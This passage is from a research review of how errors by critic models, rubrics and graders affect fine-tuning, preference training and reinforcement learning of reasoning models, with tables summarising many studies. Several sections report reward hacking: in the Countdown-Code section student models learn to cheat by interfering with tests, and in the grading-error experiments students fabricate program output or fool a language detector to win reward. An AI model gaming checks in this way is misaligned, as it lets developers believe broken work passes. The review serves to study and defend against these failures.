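| Judge with the rationale | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without it | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the rationale, the judge gave everything high marks and could barely tell good reasoning from bad. With it, the judge roughly reproduced the experts' scores in about 1.4% of the time the experts took. The effect is much larger than the one Sanders and colleagues found, but the rationale is also a much bigger help because it is specific to one question and reveals the solution, like the answer key that GPT-4o seems to have had in the database study. A judge that compares reasoning with one reference may also mark down a sound argument that takes a different approach.

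The rationales didn't make weak judges reliable. Most larger judges scored one model's reasoning at around 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models, given the same rationales, scored it at 0.70 to 0.89. Zhou and colleagues report scores and correlations, so their results don't separate false accepts from false rejects.

Writing a rationale for every training question would be expensive. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic published knowledge instead. For each question, a search program retrieves passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and similar sources. A large language model reads them along with the known answer and marks each reasoning step as correct or incorrect. These labels train an 8-billion-parameter PRM, which also sees the retrieved passages when it scores a trace.

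Yun and colleagues wanted to avoid the false rejects that come with labels based on continuations. They report that their critic's labels agreed better with physicians' labels than continuation-based labels did. Their PRM, Med-PRM, also beat MedS³, an earlier medical PRM trained on continuation-based labels. When each PRM picked the best of many answers, accuracy averaged 72.6% over seven benchmarks with Med-PRM and 69.5% with MedS³. The two systems differ in their training data as well as their labels, so the three-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the guidelines.

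Yun and colleagues also use the labels to choose fine-tuning data. They score each of the student's traces by its weakest step, keep the top-ranked traces for SFT, and leave out questions the student always gets right. A false accept can therefore move a flawed trace up the ranking, but only if the PRM also misses any other bad steps in it.

### Right criteria, wrongly applied

A critic with a rubric can misapply a good criterion (a critic error) or correctly apply a bad one (rubric misspecification). A better critic helps with critic errors but does not fix a misspecified rubric.

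Sanders and colleagues mostly isolated critic error by having Claude judge the same traces from which it had built the rubric. The rubric should already have described what went wrong in each failed trace, yet Claude caught only 44% of the wrong traces in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. Adding more items wouldn't fix this, because the relevant ones were probably already there. Claude either picked the wrong keywords and never retrieved those items, or retrieved them and failed to match them to the error.

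*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured misapplication on a larger scale. It uses 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a model's response meets one criterion, such as a length limit or a required format. People wrote or checked all the criteria. The paper sorts the cases by how much four judge models disagreed about them.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
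|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.7% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored little better on the hard cases than the 50% expected from guessing. Their error rates on these cases overstate everyday error rates, because Pan and colleagues removed every criterion on which the four judges agreed at first reading. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, produced the reference labels for the hard cases. People who checked a sample from both sets agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels.

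A judge's accuracy depends a good deal on whether it checks the criteria one at a time or all together. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning and checked one criterion at a time, its balanced accuracy was 82.2%. This fell to 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B lost about seven points from the same change. The rubric judge that Sanders and colleagues built presents several items together in its second pass, so splitting them up might help, though it would require one call to the model per item. This would need testing, because the accuracy figures come from judging whether instructions were followed, while the rubric judge looks for errors in reasoning.

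Judges can also identify a failure and still prefer the answer that contains it. In one case from *RubricBench*, a programmer wanted a complete replacement for a function. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide one, but chose B because it explained the problem better.

If the criteria are precise enough, a program can apply them instead of a critic model. *Beyond Outcome Verification* does this for a medical research task, judging how far a study's design could have biased its results. Published guidelines break that judgement into fixed questions and rules, so code can check each reasoning step. Training on these checks gave F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final label. The code avoids a critic model's misreadings but still depends on the guideline being right.

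### Missing and mistaken criteria

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows the distinction between reliability and validity from educational testing. A rubric is reliable if repeated use gives the same verdicts, even if they measure the wrong thing, and valid if the verdicts measure what they are meant to.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists faults in rubrics, including missing criteria and rigid criteria that impose needless requirements. In the mask problem, a rubric that checks only arithmetic would falsely accept Tyrion's second step, because six times two is 12 and the criterion that would catch the error is missing. A rigid rubric that requires the solver to find the daily total first would fail a student who correctly starts with the number of outings in two days.

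*RubricBench* gives the clearest measurement of how much bad criteria reduce a judge's accuracy. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, and the judge has to pick the answer in each pair that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the request, and with a human-written rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
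| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

(Some scores are below 50% because many of the pairs include a worse answer that is longer or better presented.)

Most judges improved only slightly when they wrote their own rubrics, while the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. The last two columns use the same judges, so the difference between them comes from the criteria. The human rubric removed between half and two-thirds of the mistakes these four judges made with their own rubrics. The remaining mistakes include misapplied criteria and judgments on pairs where people could reasonably disagree.

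One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric favours an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks whether the calculation is right, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and fails the one that asks for it.

The model-written rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of their items matched nothing in the human list. Some of those items may be reasonable criteria that the annotators left out, but the lower accuracy suggests that many are not reasonable. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

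The gap would probably be smaller for reasoning steps, where it is usually clearer what makes a step wrong. *RubricBench* provides some evidence for this. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the human rubric added 19 points on science and mathematics questions but 66 on safety questions, where the model's own rubric often omitted the need to refuse.

### Credit that survives without the evidence

Some mistakes are hard to attribute to the criterion or the judge alone. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

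To measure how often a judge gives credit for general remarks rather than the content a criterion requires, researchers took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. The first version kept the general remarks but removed everything that satisfied the criterion. The second kept the required content and removed the general remarks. If the judge's verdict depended on the required content, only the first version should lose credit.

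| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Treating the first column as false acceptances and the second as correct ones gives a J of about 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures are rough because Fan and Yoon tested only responses that had already received credit. Such verdicts do little to train a student model to include the required content. In Fan and Yoon's runs, training reward rose while the share of criteria that stronger judges considered met fell.

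Fan and Yoon see two causes, one of which is loose wording, and try to address both. A response that merely mentions regional differences arguably "considers the patient's location", but it doesn't "ask for the patient's location". During training, *MetaRubric* rewrites ambiguous criteria and keeps a rewrite only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel without changing the requirement. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the student fails most often.

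The other cause is a judge that gives credit for things the response doesn't contain. For each criterion, the judge now gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used, so a response that scores 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.1 for content gets at most 0.1.

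The results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, give some idea of which treatment matters more.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.6 |
| *MetaRubric* with the original criteria and weights | 9.9 |
| *MetaRubric* without the evidence checks | 11.8 |
| Full *MetaRubric* | 13.0 |

With the original rubric, the evidence checks did no better than ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain came from changing the criteria and their weights, and results on dental X-rays followed the same order. This is consistent with loose wording being the larger problem. But Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so gaps of a point or two could easily change with another run.

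## Fine-tuning experiments with flawed reasoning traces

When a critic accepts a wrong step, SFT trains the student to write that step. In most experiments, the student's final answers become only slightly less accurate as long as the errors are scattered. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage, and some of the damage doesn't show in the final answers.

### Wrong answers and random digits

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, all of which reached correct answers to competition problems. They then repeated the training with altered traces and tested each fine-tuned model on four mathematics benchmarks.

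| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled (33% / 67% / 100%) | 62.3% / 57.2% / 56.1% |
| Steps deleted (33% / 67% / 100%) | 62.3% / 53.5% / 49.5% |
| Steps replaced from other traces (33% / 67% / 100%) | 63.7% / 52.0% / 44.5% |

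Training only on wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points. Three problems on a 30-problem test account for 2.5 of those points, so the true drop could be smaller or larger.

Digit frequencies may explain the digit results. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears at least 30% of the time in each position, and each wrong digit only about 7%. A student that learns these frequencies and usually writes the likeliest digit will usually be right. When every digit is random, there is no such pattern to learn. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the sudden collapse. It also suggests that numbers matter more than the words around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likewise found that reducing traces to numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy.

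Shuffling the steps did more harm, even though the written solution at the end of each trace stayed intact. Student models trained on shuffled traces often opened with "Alternatively" or "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomising 70% of the digits. A critic that removes suspect steps could therefore do more harm than the errors themselves if later steps depend on the removed ones.

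Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of training on wrong answers in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems from Qwen3-4B, then trained one set of student models on the 22,222 correct solutions and another on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain over the untrained models. On science, coding and general questions, the two sets differed by about a point on average.

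The comparison somewhat favours the wrong traces, because there are 16% more of them and they lean towards harder problems, which are the ones Qwen3-4B gets wrong. But another result is hard to dismiss. On the training problems themselves, a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on only wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on only right ones, so it had evidently not memorised the wrong answers.

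Yu and colleagues conclude that student models mostly learn how to organise a long solution, using knowledge they already have. Traces may also work better when they resemble the student's own writing. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can train a student better than correct human-written ones, and attributes this to the closer resemblance.

### Planted errors that carry through to the answer

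A wrong answer doesn't show how much of a trace is wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, controlled the amount of error by planting one mistake in each trace and recalculating everything after it. In one problem, about the number of students in a class, the correct solution begins 6 × 2 = 12 and ends with 18. If a program changes the 6 to an 8, the later steps follow from 16 and the answer becomes 24.

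The experiments used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and GSM8K problems. The 361 versions of the training data differed in the type of error, its place in the trace, the share of corrupted traces, and whether the error affected the reasoning, the final answer or both. A test problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every trace was corrupted, and with the worst version the model lost nearly all its accuracy.

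The damage was much greater than in the other two experiments. GSM8K solutions are only a few lines long, so one early error spoils most of the trace, whereas a long failed solution to a competition problem can contain many good steps. The planted errors also included consistent mistakes, such as adding where the solution should subtract, which a student can learn as a rule. Inserting a random number did the least damage of the six error types. This only partly fits the explanation for the random digits, because randomly altering the results of calculations did more damage.

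Errors in the first equation hurt the fine-tuned model more than errors in the last. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and wrong reasoning followed by the right answer did the least. Checking traces against an answer key lets this least harmful kind through, as with Tyrion's "2 days in a day". But Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, and a developer who uses a rubric critic often wants sound steps as well.

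### Right answers after invalid steps

It is difficult to check whether reasoning steps written in ordinary language are sound, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes. The search algorithm A* finds a path through a maze and keeps a log of the squares it considers. The log serves as the reasoning trace, and a program can check every line.

They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its log and solution. For other models, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log for a different maze. The table gives results for two kinds of maze, with each model tested on the kind it was trained on.

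| Training text | First kind: right paths / valid traces among them | Second kind: right paths / valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logs | 79.9% / 97.7% | 56.2% / 81.1% |
| Logs from other mazes | 83.3% / 0% | 89.1% / 0% |

A student trained only on solutions found the path in 10% of mazes of the first kind, so training on irrelevant logs helped a great deal. On the second kind, irrelevant logs helped more than correct ones. A developer who looked only at the paths would prefer the student whose traces are always invalid.

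Mixing relevant and irrelevant traces gave a different result. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes of the first kind, accuracy fell when a few traces were irrelevant and recovered only when most or all were. With a quarter, half and three-quarters of the traces irrelevant, accuracy was 65%, 62% and 60%, and the share of correct paths with valid traces was 85%, 81% and 30%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. A critic's filtered data would normally contain a minority of bad traces, and in that range accuracy fell as the share of bad traces rose.

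The benefit of irrelevant traces also disappeared when the student model was already pretrained on language. After fine-tuning on mazes of the first kind, Qwen3-8B solved nearly all of them with any of the three types of training text. On a related kind it hadn't trained on, it solved 78.2% after training on solutions alone, 76.6% with irrelevant traces and 99.3% with correct traces. In the last case, every trace that led to a correct path was valid. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their other results, but correct traces seem to matter more for pretrained models, which are the ones developers fine-tune.

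### What filtering gains and what false rejects cost

If flawed traces do little harm to accuracy, removing them should bring little benefit. In one test, Yu and colleagues started with 512 right solutions and added as many as five wrong ones for each. Average accuracy rose from 20.4% with no wrong solutions to 26.4% with the largest mixture, so filtering out all the wrong solutions would have lowered accuracy by six points. The largest mixture had six times as many solutions and got six times as much training, which probably explains some of the gain. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew towards 5,120.

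Training a student model on its own filtered solutions can also yield little improvement. In *Woodpecker Distillation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solve problems, then trained it on the solutions with correct answers. Its average over 1,763 test problems rose from 53.4% to 53.8%, a difference of about seven problems. They didn't train on the unfiltered solutions, so the experiment can't separate the filter's effect from that of training on self-written text. The database study had a similar limitation.

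Repairing traces has also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues inserted short hints from a weaker model into failed solutions. This rescued some of the solutions, but training on the repaired solutions was much less effective than inserting the hints. The finding agrees with the pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, but the models in that pilot already solved 86% to 92% of the test questions before training, which left little room for improvement.

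False rejects make the dataset smaller, which matters mainly when good traces are scarce. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 traces from QwQ and got results no worse than with 17,000. A critic that wrongly discarded more than half of the larger set would not have visibly worsened the results.

Critics that reject good traces can also make the training set less varied. Yu and colleagues held the total number of sampled traces roughly constant and found almost the same accuracy with 500 different problems as with 16,000. They chose those 500 at random, however, whereas critics reject more good work on hard problems. In a test closer to that situation, they trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and it gained about as much as from 3,000 random problems. They compensated for having fewer problems by sampling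 more solutions to each, which a developer can also do.

Some developers still correct for the loss of hard problems. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites DART-Math, a dataset that rebalances the accepted solutions towards harder problems. None of these experiments removed every solution that used a particular valid method, as a rigid rubric might. Sampling more solutions wouldn't bring that method back, because the critic would reject it every time.

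### Swapped labels in preference pairs

False rejects do more damage in preference training. In step-level DPO, the student writes two candidate next steps from the same point, and the critic chooses between them. After Tyrion's first step, one candidate might say "for two days, 6 × 2 = 12" and the other "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12". If the critic wrongly chooses the second, the student learns to prefer it.

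The DPO formula given earlier shows what random swaps do. Write m for the quantity inside σ, which is positive when the student has moved towards the better step. A correctly labelled pair pushes m up with a force proportional to σ(−m), and a swapped pair pushes it down with a force proportional to σ(m). If a share ε of similar pairs is swapped, the forces balance when

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With no swaps, m can keep growing. With 10% of pairs swapped, it settles at about 2.2, and with 50% it stays at zero. Random swaps below 50% therefore weaken the preference without reversing it, but they become more disruptive as the student learns. At the start of training, a swapped pair affects m as strongly as a correct one, but at m = 2.2 its effect is nine times as strong. If the swaps follow a pattern the student can recognise, such as a particular notation, it can learn the reversed preference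 for those steps.

Suppose the pipeline keeps a pair of steps only when the critic passes one and fails the other. The critic then swaps the labels only if it both accepts the wrong step and rejects the sound one. The critic from the filtering example, with 20% false accepts and 5% false rejects, would rarely make both mistakes on the same pair. But it would also create pairs in which neither step is better, by rejecting one of two sound steps or accepting one of two wrong ones.

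| Pairs kept for training | 5% of steps wrong | 20% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step preferred to wrong step | 45% | 76% |
| One sound step preferred to another | 54% | 19% |
| One wrong step preferred to another | 0.5% | 4% |
| Wrong step preferred to sound step | 0.6% | 1% |

This calculation assumes that the critic's mistakes are independent. On easy problems, more than half of the pairs would contrast two sound steps, because most steps are sound and the critic occasionally rejects one. Random rejections mostly cancel out, but if the critic always rejects steps in a valid, unusual style, DPO will train the student to avoid that style. A less accurate critic would also swap more labels. One with the error rates reported for GPT-4o on PRMBench would swap about 13% of the pairs that contrast a sound step with a wrong one. In pipelines that pair steps by score, as *PRO-Step* does,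 a single misranking can swap a pair.

Rejected examples can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained their student on the difference between hints that led to right answers and hints that led to wrong ones, inserted at the same point in a solution. The contrast is similar to the one in DPO, though the method is different. The student averaged 54.8% when trained with both kinds of hint and 22.1% with only the successful ones.

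### Cheating that appears only after further training

In all the experiments described so far, flaws either showed up after fine-tuning or didn't matter much for accuracy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw that stayed almost invisible until reinforcement learning. Its student models solve number puzzles in a small programming environment, where they can earn the reward honestly, by solving the puzzle, or cheat by interfering with the test. The researchers could tell which had happened because they could check the true solution separately.

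In one experiment, researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, had passed by cheating, which the filter couldn't catch because it relied on the same test.

Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, six didn't learn to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned those six on the filtered solutions, and the models still almost never cheated. Then they applied the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Testing the models right after fine-tuning would have given little warning that some would later learn to cheat.

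Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always used the teacher's kind of cheating, while a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone used another kind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on an ordinary programming benchmark, where the share of its solutions passing the visible tests that involved cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

The share of bad traces seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used datasets of 2,000 solutions, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three. The 5% version contained 100 cheating solutions, fewer than the original dataset, with which the same model's cheating rate had stayed below 20%. The two datasets differ in size and amount of training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

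When the researchers removed every cheating solution before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other measure they tried. They could remove every cheating solution because they had an exact check of the true solution. A critic would have to recognise the cheating from the text, and because cheating solutions made up only 1.2% of the data, a few false accepts could leave a good part of them in place.

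Contaminated demonstrations don't always lead to this outcome. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), 10% of the demonstrations in the same environment contained cheating, but cheating stayed rare when training added a second reward learned from these mostly honest demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning instead reversed most of the harm from the arithmetic errors that Misra and colleagues planted. After they trained their students with GRPO, accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst version ended only 1.8 points below clean data. SFT on eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums, followed by GRPO, reached 69.3%, compared with 35% for GRPO without any SFT. The short examples mainly taught the student the answer format that the test required.

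The results differ because the experiments rewarded different things. Misra and colleagues checked answers against a key, so a planted error usually lost the student its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating earned the full reward. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, but the student has to produce it first. SFT on very few examples can make that possible. If a student cheats in one response out of 200, a training step with 32 puzzles and eight responses to each will contain about one cheating response. If the other seven responses to that puzzle fail, the cheating response gets an advantage of about +2.6, and training makes cheating more likely.

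The reward neither penalises a flaw that leaves the answer right nor favours it over sound reasoning, so such a flaw falls between these two cases. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their maze students further with GRPO. On the second kind of maze, the student trained on correct logs improved from 56% to 89% right paths, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. On the first kind, validity stayed near 98%. Reinforcement learning on answers may therefore correct a student's arithmetic and still leave its written reasoning unsound.

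## Reinforcement learning experiments with planted grading errors

Researchers study how a critic's mistakes affect reinforcement learning by taking a grader that is nearly always right, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and deliberately changing some of its verdicts. Most of these experiments change verdicts on whole answers, because a program can check an answer much more easily than a step written in ordinary language. They therefore provide indirect evidence about step critics, and some of the results apply to step critics better than others.

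### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that a student improves whenever J is positive. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. They graded the programs with unit tests and flipped verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the student solved on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
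|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The student improved at every positive J, hardly changed at zero, and lost almost all its ability at −0.1, a surprisingly steep drop for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing student wrote programs that exceeded the length limit, and that these added more false rejects because they automatically got no reward.

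The gains were roughly proportional to J. At J = 0.7, the student made nearly three-quarters of the gain it made without planted errors, and at J = 0.3 it made 40% or 23%. The runs ended after two passes through the problems, so they don't show whether students trained with noisier grades would have caught up.

For a step critic, the relevant J depends on whether single steps or whole traces earn the reward. The critic in the filtering example had a J of 0.75 on single steps but about 0.5 on ten-step traces. If a trace earned a reward only when every step passed, a run of this length might therefore give about half the clean gain.

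The two rows with J = 0.3 are an important source of the view that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. The gap is only 1.4 points, and it doesn't appear in every experiment. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with random grading errors. OLMo3-7B ended at 87.4% accuracy when the grader accepted half of the wrong answers, and at 80.0% when it rejected half of the right ones. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 82.2% with the false accepts and 84.1% with the false rejects. The mean-field model predicts that false rejects become the more harmful error once most answers are right, which fits the OLMo result but not the Qwen one.

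The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for every response in some groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the average reward on new problems stayed within 0.01 of the 0.890 reached without planted errors, and with 30% it was about 0.02 lower. These are averages over three to six runs, and the runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% could be almost 0.03. The estimate also applies only to the 90 test problems.

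Inverting every verdict in a group flips the sign of each advantage, so the student takes a step in the wrong direction. If this happens to one group in ten, nine steps forward and one back leave about 80% of the progress made without errors. Inverting the verdicts on single responses at the same 10% rate lowered the final reward more, to 0.863, compared with 0.883 for inverted groups and 0.884 with no errors. One likely reason is that a wrong verdict on one response also shifts the group's average and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of all the other responses.

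Plesner and colleagues compare unit tests to the criteria in a rubric. In another setting, they inverted one test for the whole group of responses, which is like misreading one criterion the same way for every response. The final reward was 0.881, compared with 0.852 when they inverted individual test results at random. So a critic that misreads a criterion may do less harm if it misreads it the same way for every response in the group. But they drew new errors each time a problem came up, and didn't test what happens when a critic repeats its misreading, as a real one probably would.

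They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's reward on real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges passed over 90% of the correct work, but a smaller share of the work the 4-billion-parameter judge passed was correct. False accepts seem to explain the lower reward, but each judge graded a different student's output, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

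Tolerance of random errors also depends on the student. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, and 75.9% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted, although J was still 0.4.

### Answer keys that repeat the student's mistakes

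In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys instead of random flips. The wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Shao and colleagues had built this dataset for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) and reported that models learned well from it. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and some manual review. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, and removed them.

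A student trained only on wrong answer keys scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

Wrong keys can do more harm than random errors, whose effect was mild, because they concentrate the errors on particular questions. On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts the student's most common wrong answer. If that answer makes up 30% of the student's wrong answers, J on that question is −0.3. If 10% of questions have such keys and the rest have correct ones, J still averages 0.87, but training reinforces the student's most common mistake on that 10%.

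The rewards fit this account. The student earned about two and a half times as much reward when the answer key was wrong as when it was right, because it already tended to give the same wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The student's answers also became less varied, and with several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

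Zhu and Kang list rewards for intermediate steps as untested. Their result is still a warning for step critics, because a critic can share the student's misconceptions. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are grading. A critic that makes the same mistake as the student at some step will reject the right step and accept the wrong one every time the problem comes up.

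### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted grading errors that depend on what the student writes. They trained students on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which the students solved about 20% of the time at the start. They distinguish three bad outcomes. In a delay, the student learns more slowly but ends near the result it reaches with error-free grading. In a plateau, it improves but stops well short of that result. In a collapse, it gets worse.

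| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In the bottom two rows, the grader makes the same kind of mistake, so the difference between them must come from how the student models responded to it. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and mostly still solved the sum correctly. Once every response in a group earns the reward, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the made-up output was −33.054.

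Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect grader would give responses containing the pattern. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others in their groups. They trained a separate student for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to plateaus.

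How often the student already uses a phrase can determine the result. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the student trained with the first, which appeared in 12.8% of its initial responses, ended with 2% of its answers right, while the student trained with the second, which appeared in 5.9%, reached 89%. With four responses per question, almost four in five groups of responses would not contain the rarer phrase. Training on those groups rewards right answers written without it, so the student probably stopped using the phrase before the false accepts could reinforce it.

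This makes the initial error rate a poor guide to how well the student ends up. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the students reached a plateau. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the students ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this one-sided grading pushed the student to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

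When the grader accepted a response containing "python" only half the time, the students didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a clean grader. A critic that gives the same wrong verdict every time may therefore be more dangerous than an erratic one, although researchers usually value consistency in a judge.

A student also has to be able to produce the pattern for a grading error to affect it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. The main results held for a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

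False rejects were much less harmful in these experiments, because the students could usually avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo fooled the language detector, and both then learned the task. But if a grader rejects every answer in some field, the student gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

If a step critic had similar blind spots, the student would have more chances to trigger them, because a phrase that occurs in 1% of steps appears in about 18% of twenty-step traces. If each step earns its own reward, a single false accept is enough to raise the student's total reward, but if the reward is the product of all the step scores, the phrase has to make the critic accept every wrong step in the trace.

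### Twelve verdicts among 750 questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that false rejects can do lasting harm. Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. They used 750 training questions in each run and tested the models on about 750 others.

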